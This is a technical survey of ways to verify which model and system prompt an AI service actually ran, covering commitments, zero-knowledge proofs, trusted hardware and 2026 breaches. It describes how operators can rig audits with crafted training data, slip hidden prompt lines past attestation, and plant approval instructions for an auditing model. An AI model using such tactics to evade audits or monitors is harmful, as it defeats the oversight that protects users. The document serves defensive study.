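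A bank that expected such a rule could fabricate its log with the trick that defeats TOPLOC, by committing to logits based on a second run under the declared prompt. The team proves that fabricated logits don't help an operator with a fixed computing budget, because an operator with enough compute to produce better logits could have served the better model. This argument doesn't apply to a bank that is willing to pay for the second run. The bank could instead search for a favourable seed, because the design lets the operator choose it.

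To rule out a hidden prompt, the operator would have to prove more than which weights it used. Let s be the system prompt, d the retrieved documents and tool results, and T the chat template that joins them with the customer's question x. The statement then becomes:

I know W, s, d, ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ such that

com_W = Commit(W; ρ₁)

com_s = Commit(s; ρ₂)

com_d = Commit(d; ρ₃)

y = F(W, T(s, d, x), r)

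The seed r has to depend on a random value from the customer, and y has to be the text that the customer received, after any filters. In Sable, the seed comes from such a value and every token must match exactly. A bank that generated an answer with an undeclared line in its prompt could prove that answer under the declared prompt only if both prompts led to the same text.

Song designed FlashProve-Next to prove a similar statement. Its commitment covers the whole configuration, and each proof uses the committed prompt without revealing it. FlashProve-Next also works with ordinary floating-point serving. The proof checks only a random selection of calculations and tokens, and it has to tolerate some errors. By default, an operator can pass even if just under half the tokens break the sampling rule.

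This tolerance is reasonable against an operator that swaps models to save money, but it still lets an operator steer answers. The bank could change "fixed-rate" to "variable-rate" in a 200-token answer and break the rule for about 0.5% of the tokens. Song notes that the system does not prevent small changes to the output. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 checks instead of 315, about 6.6 times as much proving work, and the altered loan recommendation would still pass.

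Song also excludes the truth of tool results. A proof that the model read a certain rate sheet can't show that the sheet lists all the bank's loans.

### Committed prompts that stay secret

If the bank proves the longer statement for every answer, customers can compare com_s across their conversations. The same value in March and June means the bank used the same system prompt in both conversations. The bank can't give one borrower a different prompt without publishing a different commitment.

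A scheme like this would have revealed the July 2025 change to Grok if the commitment had covered the code upstream of the bot. When the three unpublished lines went live, xAI would have had to publish a new commitment, or its proofs would have failed. Outsiders would have learned when the change happened, but not what it was.

Customers still don't know what the committed prompt says. If the line "Recommend the variable-rate loan" was in it from the first day, every proof is valid and the commitment never changes. A fixed prompt can also make the model treat customers differently, for example by telling it to recommend the expensive loan to anyone who mentions an inheritance.

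The bank could privately open the commitment to a regulator by handing over s and ρ₂. The regulator would recompute Commit(s; ρ₂) and check it against the published value. Customers would have to trust the regulator's reading of the prompt, but the bank couldn't show the regulator a different prompt from the one in the proofs.

The bank could also keep the prompt secret from everyone and prove a fact about it, such as that the phrase "variable-rate" does not appear. Such a proof is easy to get around, because "Prefer loans whose interest can change" has the same effect. A regulator who can't read the prompt would learn more by testing how the committed system behaves.

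### A committed model that passes a rigged audit

Luck and colleagues show how such a test can fail even when all the cryptography works. In their experiments, a committed model scored over 99% on the auditor's data but under 30% on fresh data from the same source, on yes-or-no questions where random guessing would score about 50%. The audited and deployed models were identical, so a proof of identity would have passed for every customer.

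The attack works when the provider sees the audit data before committing to a model. Take an insurance company that wants to deny claims and knows which 1,000 claims the auditor will use. It builds its training data as follows:

1. It includes the 1,000 audit claims with the correct decisions.
2. For each audit claim, it adds copies in which one feature is slightly higher or lower, and labels each copy "deny". A claim with ten numerical features gives 20 copies.
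3. It trains an ordinary decision tree on all of this until the tree fits the data perfectly.

The tree decides the audit claims correctly and denies any claim that isn't almost identical to one of them. The company can prove in zero knowledge that it trained the tree honestly, because the deception is in the training data. To reach accuracy below 30%, the researchers used a variant that trains the tree to give wrong answers outside the audit set.

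A similar attack made unfair models look fair. The gap between two groups' approval rates was close to zero on the audit data and close to the maximum on fresh data. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reliably detect the attack, because the attacker can add more copies of the audit data until the two look alike. Six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable.

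The main experiments used decision trees on six small tabular datasets, with only preliminary tests on neural networks. Cheating may be even easier with a chatbot. If the mortgage bank knew the regulator's questions, it could list them in its secret prompt with the right answers and apply its hidden line to everybody else.

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is to change the order of events, in a protocol they call commit-sample-prove:

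1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on those cases.

A provider that learns the questions only after step 1 can't tailor the model to them. The number of cases determines how precise the result is. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow, n the number of cases and δ a margin. The auditor accepts the model if it gets at most a share t + δ of the cases wrong. The chance of accepting a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

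2e^(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, this is less than 0.1%. If the limit is 5%, the auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%.

The auditor can't safely reuse the test cases, because the provider has now seen them. For the mortgage chatbot, the commitment would have to include the system prompt, and any change to the prompt would require a new audit with new test cases. The remedy also doesn't work for certificates about how a provider trained its model, because the provider supplies the training data.

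An average can also hide rare harm. If the bank's prompt steers one customer in 1,000 to the wrong loan, it raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. To guarantee a limit that tight, the auditor would need a δ of 0.0005 and about 15 million test cases. An auditor who suspects that the bank steers wealthy borrowers could use far fewer test cases by drawing them only from that group.

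## Attestable Audits: binding evaluation and use to trusted hardware

Cryptographically proving a single reply takes dozens of times as much computation as generating it. Specialised hardware can provide evidence with less computation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a machine that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the result. This removes the weak point of the hash comparison in DIB-Bench, where the operator measured its own system. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses these signatures to link a model's safety test to its later conversations.

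### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what is running in a TEE. If the bank ran its mortgage chatbot in one, a customer's app could check it as follows:

1. The processor reserves memory for the TEE and encrypts it. The server's operating system never has the keys.
2. As the chatbot software loads, the processor hashes it. The result is the measurement m, say 4f0a.
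3. The software generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
4. The app sends a fresh nonce n.
5. The processor signs the measurement, the public key pk and the nonce with a key that the hardware protects, which gives σ = Sign(m ‖ pk ‖ n).
6. The app checks the signature, and a chain of certificates that links the signing key to the chip maker, such as Intel. It also checks that the nonce is its own and that m is the value it expected.
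7. The app encrypts the customer's question so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The nonce stops the bank from replaying a statement from before it changed the software, as *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains. The public key stops the bank from attesting one server and answering customers from another. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a TEE that creates its key pair at startup and has the hardware sign the public key together with the measurement. The bank's other server doesn't have the private key, so it can't read the question.

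The app also has to know that 4f0a is a good value. If the software is open source and always builds to the same file, anyone can build it and compute the hash. If the software is secret, the app has to take the value from the bank. The app then learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

The launch measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. Imamura describes a Linux feature that hashes files the software opens later and adds each hash to a register. The register works like a hash chain, so nobody can remove an entry from it. A policy decides which files the feature measures. Text that arrives over the network is not a file, so it goes unmeasured unless the software in the TEE hashes it.

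Large models run on GPUs, which need protection of their own. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs. It also produces a signed report, so the app checks two reports, one from Intel's hardware and one from Nvidia's. If the app checked only Intel's, it couldn't verify that the GPU running the model was protected.

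### How Attestable Audits works

The design has four parties. The provider has a model with secret weights. The auditor has secret test questions, which it shares only with a regulator. The user wants to know whether the model that answers them is the one that passed the test. None of them has to trust the server's owner, who might copy the server's memory or restore it to an earlier state. "Attestable Audits" sets six security goals.

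| Goal | What it requires | How the design meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The test result identifies the model | The TEE hashes the model it receives |
| Audit verifiability | The result comes from an approved version of the test | The TEE also hashes the test code and questions |
| Confidentiality | The auditor can't see the weights, and the provider can't see the questions | Both parties encrypt their files for the TEE |
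| Transparency | Outsiders can check the software and the hashes | The base software, build scripts and signed results are public |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session reaches the next | Each session starts in a fresh TEE with empty memory |
| Output verifiability | A user can prove which model gave a reply | The TEE signs every reply |

The protocol has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the test machine, a TEE compresses it and signs the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
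2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor each check a TEE's attestation and upload their encrypted files. The TEE runs the test, produces a single score R and publishes a signed statement in a transparency log. The statement links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. **Use.** A new TEE fetches the signed statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The provider loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the hash doesn't match. The user then sends a question x and gets a reply y.

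With each reply, the user gets a signature over

H(W) ‖ x ‖ y ‖ R

where W is the model's weights. This connects the test to the conversation, because the same hash appears in the audit statement and in the reply. If the bank tested model A and served a cheaper one, the TEE would refuse to start the session.

The encrypted upload also makes the audit harder to rig, because the attack by Luck and colleagues depends on knowing the test cases in advance and the provider never sees them. The provider could still submit twenty models and show customers only the best score. Imamura warns of this selective disclosure in a related design and recommends that customers decide in advance which audits they require.

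Attestable Audits says that the signature covers the test score, but its pseudocode for the audit stage signs the hashes of the model and the test without the score. If the score is unsigned, someone could attach a better one to a genuine signature. The protocol also lets a provider serve the full model after the auditor has tested only the compressed version. The signed hashes prove that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

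### The Llama-3.1 prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Amazon also signs the attestations, so users have to trust Amazon. The enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, so the team ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 with 4-bit weights on a CPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news summaries (XSum) and attempts to provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). The last column shows results for the same model with 16-bit weights on a GPU.

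| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

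With the same number of cores, the model ran only about 10% slower in the enclave than outside it. Each token cost 2.2 times as much as without the enclave, because the team had to rent an eight-core machine to run the enclave on four cores. Compared with the GPU, the enclave cost 48 times as much per token. "Attestable Audits" advertises a factor of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes almost two minutes, which might be acceptable for a short audit but not for a chatbot.

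The enclave did little or no harm to accuracy. With 500 questions, chance could explain the differences among the first three columns. The team attributes the gap with the GPU version to the compressed weights and a different context size. The enclave version scored 57.4% when they excluded replies that their software couldn't parse.

### Where the bank puts the system prompt

The signature on each reply has no separate field for a system prompt. In the pseudocode, the model receives only the user's question, so a strict implementation would have no system prompt. A mortgage chatbot needs one, and whether a hidden line in it can be detected depends on where the bank puts the prompt.

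The processor hashes the prompt at launch along with the rest of the measured software. If the bank adds "Recommend the variable-rate loan", the measurement changes and the customer's app rejects it. But every edit to the prompt, even a corrected spelling mistake, requires a new software release and a new published measurement.

**The software loads the prompt later as ordinary data.** The measurement covers the program's instruction to fetch the system prompt from the bank's server, but not the text it fetches. The bank can therefore add its line without restarting anything and still pass every check, even though the attestation is genuine and the hardware works correctly.

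**The software loads the prompt later and puts its hash in each signed reply.** Duddu and He do this in a design for private computation with language models. Their "proof of inference" is

σ = Sign(H(s, in, model, y), n)

where s is the system prompt, "in" and "model" are signed records of the inputs and the weights, and y is the output. The software hashes the copies that the model reads in protected memory, so the bank can't substitute another text after the hash. If the prompt is private, its owner publishes a commitment, and the customer compares the hash with that.

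The table shows what the customer's app would see, again with invented hashes.

| How the chatbot gets its prompt | Signed values with the declared prompt | Signed values with the hidden line | Does the app notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the measured software | Software 4f0a | Software d16b | Yes |
| Loaded later as data | Software 4f0a | Software 4f0a | No |
| Loaded later, hash in each reply | Software 4f0a, prompt 6c1d | Software 4f0a, prompt a94e | Yes |

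Unlike in the DIB-Bench example, the bank can't just report 6c1d, because the measurement 4f0a covers the software that computes the hash. If the bank alters that software to always report 6c1d, the measurement changes.

Two methods avoid a slow hardware signature on every reply. Duddu and He have the hardware certify a signing key inside the TEE once, and that key signs the replies. Alternatively, the software can put the replies to many customers into a Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root.

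The audit score has a similar gap. Schnabl and colleagues ran their benchmarks with their own short system prompts, such as an instruction to act as a professional summariser. The score R therefore describes model A under the auditor's prompts. The bank could truthfully show customers that score while running model A under an untested prompt. To prevent this, the auditor would have to test the model with the bank's prompt and sign the hash of both.

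### What else the signature has to cover

A signed prompt hash is not enough if the bank can get the same effect by changing another part of the configuration. In DIB-Bench, the hashes matched perfectly even though an unlisted chat template contained an instruction.

| Part that the signature leaves out | How the bank could use it |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Put the hidden line in the frame around the conversation |
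| Sampling settings | Raise the score of the token "variable" before the model chooses |
| Tools and retrieval | Add the line to a rate sheet that the model reads |
| Post-processing | Change "fixed-rate" to "variable-rate" before the software signs the reply |

To exclude all of these, the TEE could sign

m ‖ H(W) ‖ H(s) ‖ H(g) ‖ H(d) ‖ x ‖ y ‖ n

The measurement m has to cover the chat template, the code that calls tools and every filter. The other new values are hashes of the settings g, which include the rule for choosing the random seed, and of d, the retrieved documents and tool results. The reply y must be the text the customer receives. If the bank edits the reply after it leaves the TEE, the signature no longer matches.

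The measured software also has to keep the bank's staff out, because an administrator who could log in to the running TEE could change a file without changing the launch measurement. An outsider can rule this out only by reading the code or relying on someone who has read it.

Imamura describes a practical arrangement for closed models, in which the server software is open source but the weights stay secret. Anyone can check from the code that the server hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the attestation. The same server could also hash the prompt, the settings and the documents. Customers would trust those hashes for the same reason they trust the hash of the weights.

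### Auditing a secret prompt inside a TEE

Even a complete signature doesn't reveal what the committed prompt says, and the bank may refuse to let even a regulator read it.

Imamura and Rowstron both propose running the audit inside a TEE. In Imamura's design, a measured audit program examines a secret file and signs its verdict together with the file's hash. The file can be source code, weights or a configuration, and the audit program can be a language model with published instructions. A customer who finds the same hash in the verdict and in a signed reply knows that the verdict applies to the prompt used to produce that reply.

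Rowstron built a version with a language model as the auditor and tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits of the secret material. With a limit of 40 questions, an outsider can extract at most 80 bits, about ten characters of text. A regulator could ask the auditor whether the bank's prompt favours one loan over another. The model might also detect a reworded instruction that a search for a fixed phrase would miss.

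The bank could try to fool the auditor by adding a sentence to the prompt telling any reviewer to approve it. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text away from a model that has to read the files. The system instead uses a hash chain to record everything the auditor reads, so the attempt leaves evidence. Neither design has a track record with system prompts. Imamura's prototype checks only the syntax and security of Python scripts.

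### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting only a guardrail, a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. The proposal is for operators who want to prove something about their service without revealing anything about their prompt.

The operator starts a TEE with an open-source program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures that program. The operator loads its private agent, including the system prompt, as secret data only after this measurement. All messages to and from the agent pass through the guardrail. The TEE signs the measurement together with H(x, y), the hash of the question and the answer.

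The user learns that this particular guardrail was running when the agent produced the answer and that nobody has changed the answer since, but not which instructions the agent had. This design treats the prompt as ordinary data, so the mortgage bank could add its hidden line and every proof would remain valid.

A valid proof doesn't show that the answer is safe either, and Jin and colleagues warn operators not to advertise it that way. They tested two guardrails with the agent software OpenClaw. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, caught 54% of the unsafe messages. Loki, which checks facts through web searches, caught 81% of the false claims. "A variable-rate loan may suit you" is neither harmful nor clearly false, so both would probably let it through. A dishonest operator can also test misleading answers against the open-source guardrail until one passes.

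A guardrail written for this purpose could help more, for example by blocking any recommendation that doesn't state the cost of both loans. The rule would apply whatever the hidden prompt contained, and customers could read it in the published code. But the bank could still favour one loan through its wording.

The prototype has two further gaps. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the TEE and was called through an API, so the API provider could have added its own instructions, as OpenAI apparently did when Willison asked GPT-5 for the date. In the version the team deployed on Telegram, the signed data leave out the user's question, so a bank could present a signed "Yes, that loan would suit you" from one conversation as the answer to a different question.

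The TEE made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower, and each signature took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary one that could run the agent. These figures are for an agent that calls a model running elsewhere, so they don't include the slowdown or expense of protecting the model itself.

### The dispute over cost and hardware

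Cai and colleagues, whose tests showed that a compressed model easily passes outside checks, recommend TEEs as the most robust remedy. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without confidential mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%. With a single request, it reduced throughput from 117 to 99, or 15.4%. They argue that the 64-request result matters more, because operators serve many customers at once and charge by the token. Confidential mode also increased the wait for the first token by 16% with 64 requests and 9% with one.

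*IMMACULATE* cites earlier work that puts the overhead at about 20% on H100 chips, which it calls modest. It mainly objects that only certain Nvidia GPUs have the feature. Companies that run their models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia or Ascend chips would need a costly redesign. The two papers share an author, Dawn Song.

Other measurements vary widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found throughput losses of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs, with smaller losses when the GPU handled more and longer requests together. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a study for Anonym, a part of Mozilla. They report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower speed. As a share of normal throughput, as Cai and colleagues calculate it,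 the losses are 15% and 17%. The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. The team had turned off Secure Boot, a check on the startup software, so they don't present their set-up as fully secure.

Asad and Grunseid's tests of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs explain much of this spread. The arithmetic on the GPU runs at full speed in confidential mode, but communication is slower because the processor and the GPU encrypt every command. Each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test that imitates one step of text generation, the step took 2.4 times as long as normal when the software sent its 181 commands separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them into one.

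| Measured by | GPU | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | 64 requests at once | 3% |
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | One request at a time | 15% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Smaller loss with larger batches | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Steady stream of requests, two models | 15% and 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Tuned software, four or eight GPUs | 1.5–3% |
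| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Standard software, one GPU | 35–39% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also published the high ones. They didn't measure how long attestation takes. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system tested on Nvidia's H200, provides some of the missing data. Its attestation layer did not increase the model's response time.

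The 20% that *IMMACULATE* cites is therefore realistic for an operator that only turns on confidential mode, but too high for one that also tunes its software. Even a 40% loss of throughput raises the cost per reply only by a factor of 1.7, far less than a proof from Sable or FlashProve would.

Attestation also works better than random audits against hidden prompts, because every reply has its own signature and a borrower who was steered can check the reply that steered them. The bank can't pass the check by running the model again under the declared prompt, because the signed hash comes from the run that produced the answer. All of this depends on nobody extracting the chip's signing key, which researchers with physical access to a machine have done.

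The hardware objection is harder to answer than the one about speed. Nvidia's newer GPUs can work together in confidential mode, as the tests with eight B200s show, so large models no longer have to fit on a single chip. But this doesn't help a company whose servers run on TPUs. Cai and colleagues add that attestation works only if operators volunteer it and use open-source serving software, which lets outsiders work out the expected measurement. A bank that runs an open model on rented Nvidia GPUs could do both for its mortgage chatbot. If the bank uses a developer's API instead, it can attest its own prompt and filters, but only the developer can attest the model.

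## Attested inference in commercial services and its failures in 2026

Apple has run attested AI servers for the public since 2024. Its system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Several smaller companies also sell access to models inside TEEs, and in November 2026 attackers got into two of them without breaking the hardware.

### How Apple joins a log to the running software

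A transparency log on its own would not have exposed Grok's undeclared prompts, because it shows only what a company declared. Apple narrows this gap by making the user's device consult the log before it sends anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement of the design, describes the process:

1. Apple enters the measurement of each software release in a public, append-only log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days.
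2. A server, which Apple calls a node, attests to the measurement of the software it is running.
3. The device looks for that measurement in the log.
4. If the measurement is there, the device encrypts the request to that node's public key. Otherwise it doesn't send the node any data.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the device's rule as a formula. With m(B) for the measurement of software B and 𝓛 for the log, the device accepts a node if

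VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ 𝓛

Under this rule, the mortgage bank couldn't log one program and run another, because the customer's app would refuse to connect.

But the rule accepts any release in the log. Suppose the bank logs release 4f0a, which has the declared prompt built in, and release d16b, which adds the hidden line. The app accepts both, so the bank can choose which one answers each customer. Anyone who compares the two releases can find the hidden line, but the app doesn't compare them.

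Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with a small simulation of such a service on their own computers. Two servers with different, logged measurements processed photographs. Both returned the finished picture, but the second also stored a gradient, a value that developers use to train models. The client accepted both servers, and their outputs were byte-for-byte identical for all 27 test photographs. The researchers reconstructed a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of stored data per photograph. The client did reject the second server once they removed its measurement from the log, so the check itself worked. They say the experiment is not evidence that Apple keeps such data.

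### Whether Apple's log covers weights and prompts

Apple promises log entries for "all code running on PCC". In its 2024 announcement, it makes a weaker promise for the model's weights, which get the same integrity protection as Apple's system files. This protection makes it hard for an intruder to alter the weights on a node, but the public can't use it to check which weights Apple installed. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, Apple promises to publish all binaries (compiled programs) but doesn't mention weights or prompts.

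In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the contents list of Apple's longer security guide. The list includes a chapter called "Runtime Configuration and Assets", whose summary describes adjustable settings and files from the cloud that "manage node behavior during boot sessions". An appendix covers the programs whose configuration can change while a node is running. Some of what shapes a node's behaviour can therefore change without a new software release. It is unclear from the list whether that includes weights or prompts, or whether a device would detect the change.

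In the 2024 design, the device builds the request, including the prompt, the choice of model and its settings. This helps an auditor because researchers can reverse-engineer a device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues did this on dedicated Macs in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). They worked out how the device communicates with PCC and sent their own requests, some with an altered system prompt. If Apple added an undeclared line to the prompt on the device, other researchers could probably find it the same way. But the 2026 contents list describes agents that run on the nodes and coordinate tools over several steps. These may assemble prompts on the server, where inspecting a device would not reveal them.

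Dittmar and colleagues also had to check whether the model changed during their tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. Google and Apple had announced a new model in January. The researchers repeated some earlier requests and got the same results. Like the other black-box tests, this one could miss a small change, such as a switch to a slightly compressed version of the model. A published hash of the weights would have let the researchers check this directly.

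Their benchmark results raise a similar doubt. Using the prompting method Apple described in 2024, they got noticeably lower scores than Apple had published. They think differences in set-up are the main reason, but they also list the possibility that Apple benchmarked a slightly different model from the one in PCC.

### Confidentiality without integrity

Most of these services promise confidentiality, which means the operator can't read the customer's prompt. A hidden instruction violates integrity, because the operator has changed the configuration without the customer's knowledge. The mortgage bank could keep every question secret from its own staff and still steer the answers. Its software would decrypt the question inside the TEE, add "Recommend the variable-rate loan", send the answer and delete everything.

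Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) illustrates the difference. It sets out design principles for keeping users' data and the model's weights secret, but doesn't describe a running service. The model's owner must be able to check which software receives the weights. A similar check for users on the software that receives their data is optional. The white paper calls this check beneficial and notes that users who lack it have to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. An auditor who suspects the model's owner needs this optional check.

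Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI has also published a white paper and said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

According to Cohere's *Security Model* for its Model Vault Encrypted service, neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read a customer's prompts or the replies. Cohere also says that if somebody replaces the expected software, attestation should detect it and the client should refuse the connection. The software that runs in the TEE is open source, and outsiders can rebuild it. But Cohere's list of the components a customer must trust doesn't mention the model's weights or a system prompt, so it isn't clear that a customer could detect a change in either.

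Adding an integrity check would take little extra computation. In Duddu and He's research design, the software hashes the weights once at startup and includes that hash in every signed reply, along with the hash of the system prompt. Neither Apple's announcements nor Cohere's page describes anything similar.

### Phala

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice compete with larger companies by offering private inference. Phala and NEAR AI run models in TEEs, and Venice resells access to them. Andrew Miller, who has reviewed such services as a volunteer, wrote an article about the problems that became known at all three in November 2026.

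An experiment by the security researcher HD Moore revealed the problem at Phala. He put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to many AI providers and waited for somebody to use one. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, even though Phala serves models only from TEEs.

The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE doesn't protect. Miller writes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of Phala's production traffic went through software running in a developer bypass mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after 11 November.

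The hardware didn't fail here, but its guarantees don't cover traffic that bypasses it. A dishonest operator could exploit this by using its attested server only for customers who check. The customer's own app can guard against this by requiring valid evidence, before sending each prompt, from the machine that will read it.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes a different kind of breach. On 1 June, an attacker used a bug in Phala's management interface to change other customers' confidential machines. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. An app that had checked a machine only once, in May, would not have detected a change made in June.

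### NEAR AI

At NEAR AI, the attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE between 6 and 8 November. The attacker got in through SGLang, the open-source program NEAR AI uses to serve models. SGLang's administrative functions should require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's own proxy was supposed to block outside access to those functions, but a bug let a request through.

Attestation had correctly identified the software that NEAR AI started. That software contained the flaw, so its measurement matched the expected value. A launch measurement also doesn't change when an attacker later makes the program do something else.

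The function that the attacker abused is meant to update a model's weights while the server is running. An honest operator may have good reasons to do this. But with such a function, the bank could start an attested server with model A and replace the weights an hour later without changing the launch measurement. Hashing the weights once at startup, as Duddu and He propose, would not reveal the replacement either. The measured software would have to block such updates or hash the new weights each time.

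### Venice

Venice advertises end-to-end encryption between the customer and the TEE. In November a researcher who goes by KTibow reported that part of each request travels outside this encryption. That part includes the key that determines who can read the answer, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could therefore substitute another key and read the answers.

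KTibow also wrote that Venice or Phala could inject an instruction into a customer's conversation. Miller treats this mainly as a threat to privacy, because the injected text could make the model repeat the customer's earlier messages. The same weakness could be used to add a hidden prompt. A reseller that can insert "repeat the conversation" may also be able to insert "recommend the variable-rate loan", even while the attested server runs the correct software. KTibow reported a weakness in the design, not an actual attack.

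| Service | What attestation could establish | Where the problem was |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | Nothing about traffic that bypassed the TEE | A server in developer mode and a dashboard outside the TEE |
| NEAR AI | The expected software had started | A flaw in that software |
| Venice | Which software handled the encrypted part of a request | Data that travelled beside the encrypted part |

To catch such problems before an attacker does, somebody has to study the software and everything that can reach it.

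### Matching a measurement to readable code

Outsiders can compute the expected measurement themselves if the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that it always produces the same file. Imamura points out that a published compiled program is also enough, because anyone can hash the file. Reproducible builds are more useful to an auditor, because source code is much easier to read than a compiled program.

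Apple publishes the compiled files for PCC, but Dittmar and colleagues found that the builds are not reproducible and that Apple has released only part of the source. The files also lack symbols, the names that help a reader understand a compiled program. Outsiders can confirm which file a node runs, but learning everything the file does takes laborious reverse engineering. Apple may publish a release up to 90 days after logging it, so a release could be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company can examine it.

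Devices use tokens to prove that they may use PCC. Apple's public source code includes a check of each token's signature, but in tests the live service accepted tokens with invalid signatures. The researchers concluded that the check seems to be switched off. The immediate danger is small because an attacker would still need another valid token. But anyone who had read only the source would have been wrong about how the service behaves, and an auditor looking for a hidden prompt could make the same mistake. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but it did not change the protocol or the checks.

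Apple does more than most companies to help outside reviewers. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from 2024, introduced a tool that lets researchers run, inspect and modify the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) software on an ordinary Mac, although they test it with demonstration models. Apple has since promised them access to live nodes in a research mode. It also pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. None of the listed rewards is for showing that a node used the wrong model or prompt, though Apple will consider any security problem with a significant impact on PCC.

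For software that must stay secret, Imamura suggests compiling it inside a TEE, which signs the hash of the source code together with the measurement of the finished program. If an audit inside a TEE covers the same source hash, its verdict also applies to that program. This moves some of the trust to the compiler and the audit tools. A malicious compiler could add a hidden instruction absent from the source, and the compilation and audit certificates would both still be valid.

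### What the volunteer reviewers missed

The smaller services publish much of their code, but few people are paid to read it. According to Miller, the only professional audit was zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, the software on which Phala and NEAR AI build their services. Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty for this software. Volunteers and small companies that depend on the services therefore do most of the checking.

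One of these companies, teemoon, makes an Android app for NEAR AI. Since July 2026 it had published a review of every software image that NEAR AI released, dozens in all. Its reviewers noted in August that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside access to them. They didn't notice that one function could run code or that the proxy had a bug, as teemoon later acknowledged.

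Four volunteer reviews of the same code between March and November, including one by Miller, missed the flaw in Venice's encryption. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all of them would miss it only 6% of the time. But reviewers who read the same files with the same assumptions tend to overlook the same things, so a fourth review may add much less than this calculation suggests.

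Nobody had tried to hide these mistakes. A bank that wanted to alter its attested chatbot could deliberately add a flaw that looked like an oversight, such as a settings page with no password. Reviewers who found it might reasonably take it for an accident.

### Physical attacks by the machine's owner

All of this assumes that the hardware's reports are accurate. TEEs are designed to resist software attacks by the machine's owner, but a suspected operator may also have physical access to the machine.

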